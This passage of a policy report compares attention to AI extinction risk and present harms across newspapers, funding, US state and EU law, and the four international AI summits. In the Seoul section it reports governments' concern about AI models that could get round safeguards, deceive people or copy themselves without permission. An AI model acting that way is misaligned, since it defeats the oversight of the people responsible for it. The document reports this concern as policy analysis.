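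Newspapers may neglect both camps' main concerns. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Software sorted these articles into recurring topics, 14 of which dealt substantially with AI risk. Those 14 matched privacy, misinformation, misuse and economic or environmental harm. None matched discrimination or AI system safety, the category that includes loss of control. The newspaper published stories about extinction, but apparently too few to form a topic. Its readers are mostly interested in business, so coverage in other newspapers may differ.

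Leading American newspapers tend to emphasise AI's current effects over speculation about the future, according to *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three dailies. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 AI stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published up to September 2024. The morals that set North American stories apart included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which seem closer to the present harms discussed in *Stochastic Parrots* than to the extinction risk Bostrom writes about. North American stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to urge caution, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers controlled for how negative the stories were. North American articles unrelated to AI were also more negative.

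More recent figures show how much AI news there was, but not how much of it covered each danger. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that AI appeared in about 10% of stories from over 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026. That share barely changed, so if extinction stories became more common during those 18 months, they probably replaced other AI stories. Climate change appeared in about 2% of stories, and only about 0.05% mentioned both subjects. Journalists seem to have neglected AI's environmental harm throughout, including in years when extinction was rarely in the news.

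Reports of actual harm have increased, though not necessarily as a share of AI news. The OECD keeps a database of AI incidents reported in the press. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the data, describes their number as rising and their share of AI events as stable, but according to the OECD website the share has fallen. Coverage has also shifted among present harms. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained coverage relative to others. Deepfakes are among those that gained. TIME reports that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

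None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, when extinction risk was in the news more than at any time since 2023. Ball complains that journalists ignored critics of the warnings or put them in a "sceptics box", but he doesn't count how often this happened. Nobody has yet measured whether extinction stories displaced stories about welfare software that September.

### Money for each side

Grunewald's grant figures showed no sign that funders were abandoning work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly quadrupling its yearly support. Ford's yearly support for the DAIR Institute also rose, from about $333,000 to $550,000. But he listed no later grant to follow the MacArthur Foundation's two-year grant of $1 million to DAIR in 2021.

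Comparing the two sides is harder, because funders define their subjects differently. These are some of the largest public commitments:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four AI companies and several donors | Over $10 million | Research on testing frontier models |
| November 2023 | Ten American philanthropies | Over $200 million, no timetable | Work on present harms |
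| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million over five months | Technical research on AI safety |
| October 2025 | Ten foundations, in a coalition called Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI's effects on work, education, democracy, culture and security |

The table does not show that present harms get more money overall. The October 2025 commitment covers much more than discrimination or fraud, and it may overlap with the other large commitment, since Ford and MacArthur took part in both. The safety figures leave out Open Philanthropy's other grants, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and government funding. Britain's AI safety institute, for example, grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money.

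The commitments are evidence against the claim that money for work on present harms disappeared after 2023. These foundations might have promised more if no one had been warning about extinction, or the warnings may have persuaded some of them that someone had to fund that work.

### Three frontier acts and hundreds of other bills

Grunewald's main evidence on government policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of extinction diverted "valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Both camps lost when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, because it had contained measures against discrimination as well as reporting duties for frontier developers.

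Since then, states have done much of the legislative work on AI. State legislators proposed over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 210, in 42 states, because it focused on bills affecting private companies.

Only three states have passed acts on catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three also have laws on present harms:

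| State | Frontier models | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed September 2025: published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Chatbot safety law, signed October 2025; laws on sexual deepfakes |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025, in force from 2027: similar transparency duties | Rules for companion chatbots since November 2025; bias audits of hiring software in New York City since 2023 |
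| Illinois | SB 315, passed 2026: similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 | Ban on discriminatory AI in employment since January 2026; right to sue over sexual deepfakes since 2024 |

Industry-backed bills on catastrophe have not replaced action on everyday harms in these three states, contrary to a criticism that MIT Technology Review published in October 2026. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and a chatbot law two weeks apart. Among other things, the chatbot law makes companies remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It passed the state Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, which suggests that legislators had not lost interest in present harms.

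"Industry-backed" is only partly accurate. Anthropic supported SB 53, but technology developers and industry groups opposed both the California and New York bills, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The description may fit better now that the states have settled on a common approach. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* argues that this approach may suit the largest developers at the expense of start-ups that build on their AI models. Engine has its own members to protect, but its argument explains why a large company might come to like such a law.

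The criticism is stronger for the strictest rules on present harms. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, and another to keep children away from potentially harmful chatbots. He said both were too broad. He had made a similar objection to the catastrophe bill he vetoed in 2024, which he said would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. Concern about the burden on business, rather than talk of extinction, explains all three vetoes.

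If catastrophe bills are what blocked strict rules on discrimination, those rules should do better in states without a frontier act. They struggled in two such states, Virginia and Colorado. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on discriminatory AI in March 2025, also citing the burden on business. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. A federal magistrate judge then froze its enforcement in April 2026. Two states are a small sample, but pressure from business explains both outcomes better than competition from concern about extinction does.

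The White House added to this pressure in December 2025, when Trump ordered a review of state AI laws that his administration considers onerous. In the order, he cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of what was wrong with state laws. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* welcomes the review as a check on "fear-based regulation".

Politicians have also used present harms to argue against a law on catastrophic risk. Before Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, several members of Congress wrote to oppose it, arguing that it neglected problems such as workplace displacement. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this "bad-faith whataboutism", and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* concludes that the argument worked. Newsom gave other reasons as well, so the letter may not have been decisive, but this is one of the few documented cases in which politicians used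 one danger to argue against legislating on the other.

Some present harms have received more attention from legislators than others. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that broad laws have become even rarer in 2026, as legislators turn to separate bills on particular harms, such as those from AI in health care or employment. Engine's article lists chatbots and children among the year's main subjects. The danger a chatbot poses to a child is easier to explain to voters than the harm from a benefits formula that treats foreigners as suspects, and a law on chatbots would not help the people harmed by that formula.

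### Europe's two timetables

The strongest apparent evidence for the distraction argument comes from the European Union. Its AI Act of 2024 has one set of duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and welfare, and another for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties would have covered software like the Dutch benefits model. The EU postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. But the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, in August 2026.

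Talk of extinction does not explain the delay well. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, and they got about half of what they asked for. The Commission did not mention extinction when it proposed the delay, as it probably would have if its attention had been moving there from discrimination.

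It is harder to explain why the rules on general-purpose models were not postponed. They had applied since August 2025, so there was less left to delay, and they affect far fewer companies. Fear of extreme risk may also have protected them. That would not necessarily mean it weakened the rules that were postponed, although officials who had to defend both sets may have found the general-purpose rules easier to save.

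The two timetables also only partly match the split between extinction risk and present harms. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright, which critics such as Gebru had wanted for reasons unrelated to extinction. Only developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's bans on some uses, such as social scoring by governments, have applied since February 2025, and the law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery. As in the American states, lawmakers gave sexual deepfakes higher priority while delaying rules on hiring and welfare software.

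Whatever caused the delay, it hurts people who are refused jobs by biased software. But campaigners who blame it on talk of extinction may be criticizing the wrong people. Many of those who fear extinction also want binding rules for AI companies, while the companies that asked for the delay wanted fewer rules on both extinction risk and present harms.

### Which measures address which danger

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) classifies AI policies first by the harm each one addresses. Some policies address more than one harm, and small details in a law can determine which harms it covers. California's SB 53, for example, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It defines these as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who reports a biased hiring tool would have to rely on another law for protection.

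| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against extreme risk | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can find bias in hiring software, as in New York City | Can check a frontier developer's safety plans, as in Illinois from 2028 | Either, depending on what auditors examine |
| Incident reporting | Shows regulators patterns of fraud or wrongful decisions | Gives warning of near misses | Either, depending on which incidents count |
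| Liability | Compensates victims; in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five families' lawsuits over chatbots | Deters lesser catastrophes, but nobody could sue after an extinction | Mostly present harms |
| Whistleblower protection | Can expose a product that a company knows is harmful | Can expose dangerous models before release | Either, but extreme risk under SB 53 |
| Transparency above a compute threshold | Misses simple software such as Robodebt's, but may reach chatbots built on large models | Covers the models most likely to be dangerous | Mostly extreme risk |

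## Did the 2023 Bletchley summit put extreme risk ahead of present harms?

The British government put extreme risk first at Bletchley and said beforehand that it would. One of the four discussions about risk covered present harms, as did a paragraph in the final Declaration and part of the new AI safety institutes' work. But no trade union was on the guest list, and governments made their most specific promises about frontier models.

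### A scope with two dangers

The UK government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the meeting to frontier models and a few single-purpose systems with dangerous abilities. Officials chose to concentrate on the risks of misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control.

Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and four international forums: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly democratic governments), the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation) and the Hiroshima AI Process, run by the G7 group of rich democracies. They wrote that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks".

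The organisers' definition of AI safety would have allowed a much broader summit, such as one on welfare software. It covered deliberate and accidental harm, including psychological and economic harm, to anyone from one person to the whole world. The UK government's discussion paper for delegates also listed social harms as a third danger, alongside misuse and loss of control.

The government also did not treat a machine takeover as an established risk. The discussion paper, as quoted in the LessWrong post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that "the consequences would be incredibly serious" if it materialised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded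 ‘missed opportunity’*. Huw Price had argued much the same that summer, but neither argument settled how much time extreme risk should get.

People outside the summit had some chance to comment at 24 events beforehand, where participants raised deepfakes, phishing scams, job losses and bias, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of its consultations. However, the government had published the summit's objectives on 4 September, over a month before the first of its four main partner events on 11 October. Participants could still add topics by then, but they had little chance of changing the summit's main focus.

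### Counting the sessions

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme describes nine sessions on the first day, after an opening plenary. The government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November add three ministerial roundtables. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these descriptions.

| Sessions | Number | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including biological and cyber attacks | 1 | Extreme risk |
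| Unpredictable jumps in what models can do | 1 | Mostly extreme risk |
| Loss of control | 1 | Extreme risk |
| Effects on society, including elections, bias, crime and inequality | 1 | Present harms |
| What developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do | 4 | Mostly frontier models, with some present harms |
| AI in education | 1 | Benefits |
| Ministers: priorities up to 2028 | 1 | Benefits, skills and trust |
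| Ministers: next steps | 1 | Frontier models and election deepfakes |
| Ministers: opportunities | 1 | Benefits |

Present harms were the main subject of one of the twelve sessions and a large part of another. That is a small share, but loss of control had fewer sessions than AI's benefits did. The table leaves out a smaller meeting on the second day, where Sunak, governments, companies and experts mostly discussed testing new models.

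The session on society covered only the effects of frontier AI, so it excluded simpler software such as Robodebt's.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes summaries of the first day's discussions. The loss-of-control group, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, concluded that existing models posed no existential risk and were fairly easy to control, but that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones. The group suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development, which is close to the demand in that spring's pause letter.

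Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on society. It concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and it wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied. Other groups also raised present harms. The national policy group called for action on existing as well as emerging risks, and the scientists' group warned about concentrated power and asked for "geographical and linguistic inclusion".

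The press could not attend the roundtables, so the summaries are the best available record. But they are short, they come from the host, and they don't show how long anyone spent on each danger.

### Who was in the room

Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 came. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries, not counting Britain: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 governments and 7 international organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

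The organisers invited researchers on both sides of the dispute. The list includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the open letters of that spring, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights. It does not include Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute or any trade union.

That absence was one of the main complaints in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 5.5 million British workers, coordinated it with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the signatories wrote that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit".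 Their examples included people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about the existential risks of AI systems, and said the makers of those systems now wanted to shape the rules.

The guest list supports the complaint about workers better than the complaint about companies. Industry had 40 entries, a third of the total and fewer than academia and civil society, and some of those were small research groups rather than large technology companies. But the number of entries is a poor measure of influence, and only governments and companies appear as parties to the testing agreement from the second day.

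Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter even though both were on the guest list, so it was also not simply a protest from people who had been shut out. On 1 November, AI Now and other attendees signed a second protest, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Its signatories were seven organisations and five individuals, including Schaake, who chaired the session on society that day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, which makes it hard to read the communique as one camp's attack on the other.

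The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then require independent tests and give people a way to seek redress. They argued that a society without the institutions to handle today's problems would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow". They also acknowledged that they were "a limited few" who could not represent everyone affected, particularly people outside rich countries.

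Some ministers agreed with part of this. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters that future summits should include more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people", and more voices from poorer countries, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. She compared companies that presented their own safety policies to schoolchildren "marking their own homework". The communique used the same comparison, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quotes Sunak as saying that governments shouldn't rely on companies to mark their own homework. People with quite different fears about AI agreed that someone other than the companies should do the tests.

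The summit therefore did cover present harms. Several researchers who had documented them attended, and an ally of theirs ran a session. But the people who had suffered those harms were largely absent, and nobody there had a mandate from workers to speak for them.

### Kamala Harris redefines "existential"

While delegates met at Bletchley on 1 November, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which she said people often called existential because they could endanger humanity. She called these threats "profound" and urged global action on them. Then, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

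She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with false information. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She did not mention loss of control, one of the two dangers the British had chosen for the summit.

Harris had a point, because a wrongful arrest can ruin a life, which the phrase "near-term harm" hardly conveys. But her argument depends on changing the meaning of "existential". People who call bioweapons existential are referring to how many might die, while the threat to the pensioner is existential only to him. If the word covers both, a government can no longer use it to decide how to divide its time and money between them.

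Her policies were as broad as her definition. She announced an American AI safety institute, draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI, and the philanthropies' $200 million commitment to work on present harms. Because she had come to London partly to attend the summit, it gave present harms some of their most prominent publicity of the year. Sunak told her that afternoon that the speech was "incredibly significant", according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (2023), though a host would be expected to praise a guest's speech.

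### What the Declaration promises

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", but refers instead to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

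The Bletchley Declaration covers present harms first. In the second paragraph, governments noted that people already encounter AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice. In the third, they recognised the need to address human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, among other issues. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

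The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration put frontier risk ahead of rights and bias, both in what they undertook to do and in how urgent they considered it. On rights and bias, they welcomed work under way in other forums. They also resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", but set out no programme for doing so. On frontier models, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies in each country to deal with them. They promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and described understanding frontier risks as "especially urgent".

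None of this was binding, and the agenda let each country follow its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Campaigners against extinction risk got more specific wording than campaigners against discrimination did, but they did not get a law, a licensing requirement or a pause in development.

### What governments set up afterwards

The summit's main practical results were a report, an agreement on testing and two institutes. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) described the report as an independent study of frontier AI's capabilities and risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. The countries agreed to support it, and it later became the International AI Safety Report.

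On 2 November, ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists "national security, safety and societal risks" as things to test for.

Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which the government called the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The American institute Harris announced would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported.

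| Result | Extreme risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| State of the Science report | Dangers of frontier AI are its subject | Within scope where frontier AI is involved |
| Testing agreement | Tests for threats to national security and safety | Tests for "societal risks" |
| British institute | Tests for misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control | Tests for bias, discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation |
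| American institute | Standards for testing AI models | Builds on a NIST framework that also covers bias and privacy |
| AI for Development, an £80 million programme | None | Supports responsible AI in Africa, mainly to spread its benefits |

Present harms were a deliberate part of these plans. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed societal impacts as one of four areas for early tests, and said the institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias. The UK AI Safety Institute then recruited Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to direct this work.

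However, the institute was not a regulator, and it was to concentrate on the most advanced systems. It could discover that a new chatbot gave biased advice, but it could not order the company to fix the chatbot or compensate anyone. It was even less useful to someone refused a loan by an older program. The summit did not create the legal redress or stronger regulators that the communique's signatories had asked for.

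The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted current harms tackled "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, but it doesn't name any new body to tackle them. Election disinformation came closest to getting a specific response. Ministers called for rapid cooperation between governments and companies before the many elections of 2024, but they set up nothing to organise it.

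The summit left the strictest proposals on extreme risk for later meetings. Some participants suggested treating certain models as dangerous until developers proved them safe, and others wanted governments to test models during training.

### Did the scope have to be so narrow?

Clifford thought it "remarkable" that the organisers had brought in China and got 28 countries and the EU to sign a declaration after only ten weeks' work. Marsh reports in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the summit's focus by saying that no international discussion had yet concentrated in depth "solely on the Frontier". These points make a reasonable defence of the summit, since a meeting about one new problem could bring rivals together, and other forums already dealt with rights.

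The Declaration's text casts doubt on the first half of this defence. It mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and China signed it, so those subjects did not prevent an agreement. China had also adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which is mostly about them. A narrow subject was not enough to keep China involved either. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* pointed out that China was not among the signatories when governments moved from general principles to testing frontier models. The Declaration's vague wording may have done more than its subject to bring the signatories together.

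The defence has some force against a more demanding alternative. One complaint in the open letter was about "authoritarian biometric surveillance", and a summit that tried to agree limits on police use of facial recognition might well have lost China, and perhaps some other governments. It would take earlier drafts or an account from the negotiators to know whether a modest commitment on, say, biased hiring software would also have driven governments away.

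Donelan's half of the defence is stronger, because the first international principles on AI had left out extinction and governments had no regular meeting about frontier models. Marsh, of AlgorithmWatch, replies that well-funded organisations with ties to technology companies were already working on catastrophic risks. That is true, but those organisations could not negotiate on a country's behalf. In late 2023 governments were in some respects further along in addressing present harms. The Council of Europe was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI and human rights, and the EU was finishing its AI Act, while Bletchley produced only voluntary promises.

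But many of the governments at Bletchley did not belong to those other forums. China and Kenya were in none of the four that British officials had named. Marsh mentions Kenyan workers who were paid between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label toxic and sometimes traumatising text for ChatGPT. Kenya's government could discuss catastrophic misuse with the American and British governments at Bletchley, but the OECD or the G7 could discuss those workers without it. China and Kenya did belong to UNESCO, whose recommendation covers similar issues but is not binding. The argument that rights were being dealt with elsewhere was therefore fairly good for European countries but weak for much of the rest of the world.

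It is also uncertain whether present harms would otherwise have received more attention. Britain called the summit because it was worried about frontier models. Without that worry, it might have held a broader summit or none at all. If it would have held none, the session on society and the new institute's tests for bias were gains for work on present harms. But present harms clearly received less time than they would have at a summit of the same size on all AI risks.

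The case for leaving present harms to domestic policy was weak even in Britain. Officials had pointed to a white paper on AI regulation, but Sunak said he would not rush to regulate and asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". That is a fair question about frontier models, but it is much less persuasive about software that dismisses workers or decides benefit claims, since the communique's signatories pointed out that there was already a decade of evidence on such uses.

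## How did the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi change the agenda?

Governments kept extreme risk on the agenda in Seoul in 2024, then left it out of the declarations they signed in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. By New Delhi, the joint text was about access to AI, skills and growth rather than present harms, and it contained nothing on discrimination or human rights.

### Seoul kept frontier risk and added two subjects

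Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Besides safety, they wanted countries to discuss how to share AI's benefits more equally and encourage innovation, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second day.

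Even with two extra subjects to cover, the ministers described loss of control more precisely than governments had at Bletchley, where the Declaration referred only to "issues of control". They were concerned about models that could get round safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without permission. They counted this as a severe risk, alongside models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

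Sixteen AI companies promised in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish how they would test for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below a limit. Each company set its own limit, and the commitments gave no regulator the power to punish a company that ignored it.

The ministers were vaguer about present harms. They mentioned human rights, privacy and vulnerable groups, but not bias or fairness, which the Bletchley signatories had named. They praised the "transformative benefits" of AI in public services, including welfare, and looked forward to more automated procedures, but did not mention wrongful decisions. The Netherlands and Australia both signed the statement, even though wrongful decisions about welfare payments had caused the Dutch benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scandal.

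China signed the Bletchley declaration but neither of the Seoul texts. One of the two countries whose agreement mattered most therefore did not endorse the most detailed passage on loss of control in any of the four summits' declarations.

### Paris and the search for investment

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, the organisers divided the work into five streams: public services, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and how to govern AI internationally. None was specifically about frontier models.

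Investment attracted much of the attention in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion European fund. Macron promoted France's electricity supply with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", adapted from Donald Trump's slogan about oil drilling. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) compared the event to a tech fair and noted that a DJ closed the first day.

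RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the most detailed accounts from inside the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who counts himself part of the AI safety community, wrote that the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety plans had to book rooms in hotels around the city. But he also found discussion of current harms "notably muted". He had no reason to exaggerate this, because it weakens the claim that the camp focused on present harms had won.

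About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, their stated aims include advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, lists human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work among the statement's concerns. The signatories also noted that they had discussed AI's energy use, which was a first for the summit series, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

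### What Vance objected to

US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025) sets out his four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", too much regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He also said AI would never replace human beings. His best-remembered line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", appears in the Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

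That line sounds like a rejection of extinction risk, but the laws he criticised by name included two that deal with everyday harm: the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and the GDPR, its data protection law. He made an exception for protecting children from online predators, and American states found it easier to pass laws protecting children from chatbots than laws on biased hiring software. He also urged politicians to be suspicious when large companies ask for regulation, because the rules may protect those companies from competitors. David Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic that autumn.

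The United States did not sign the Paris statement and gave no precise reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports widespread speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. He also cites a report in the Times that the American government had insisted that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain had not signed the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. She said Britain agreed with much of it and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies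 AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues suspected that the government wanted to stay close to the United States.

Law Gazette observed that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain complained that the text was too weak on security, while Vance's speech suggests that the Americans feared it would encourage more regulation.

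### Both camps were disappointed

Trade unions and campaigners had called Bletchley a "missed opportunity" in 2023. People from both camps now used the same phrase about Paris.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the Paris summit had done too little about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, called the summit's declaration a step backwards. The institute had urged countries not to sign it, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* (CSIS).

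People who work on present harms had more to welcome. Tasioulas and colleagues were glad to see governments shift their attention away from existential threats. In its statement *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights group Access Now praised Current AI, a new initiative to fund AI in the public interest. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, liked the plan for an observatory on AI's energy use.

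They were still unhappy with the summit as a whole. Access Now said it had failed to prioritise human rights or the people AI had harmed, and that its organisers had invited few civil society groups, especially from poorer countries, while giving technology companies a prominent place. Critics had made much the same complaint about Bletchley, so the broader agenda had not by itself brought in a wider range of people. ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, found discussion of risks "largely absent" in its *AI Summit* and complained that discrimination and exploitative supply chains got much less space than the benefits of AI. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, thought the declaration did not adequately address real-world harms.

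Kak and Myers West, in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, wrote that the AI race drew attention away from what people use AI for, which they described as "surveillance, control, and job replacement". This parallels the distraction argument, but with international competition as the distraction instead of extinction.

The Ada Lovelace Institute spent 2023 asking governments to look beyond frontier risk. Yet in UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025), it criticised the Paris agenda for lacking the "safety commitments of previous summits". This suggests the Institute did not think extreme risk had been taking time from its own concerns.

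### New Delhi and access to AI

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its three themes were people, planet and progress. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to AI's role in development.

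The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 signatories: 87 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. The Week reported 88 a few days after the summit began, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The United States, China and Britain signed, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

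Those governments could agree partly because the text required so little of them. It has sections on sharing computing resources, economic growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. In most sections the signatories "take note of" a charter, platform or set of principles that countries may use if they wish, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "rights" do not appear. The closest the text comes to discussing the dangers of AI is a remark that it "remains important" to better understand AI's "potential security aspects".

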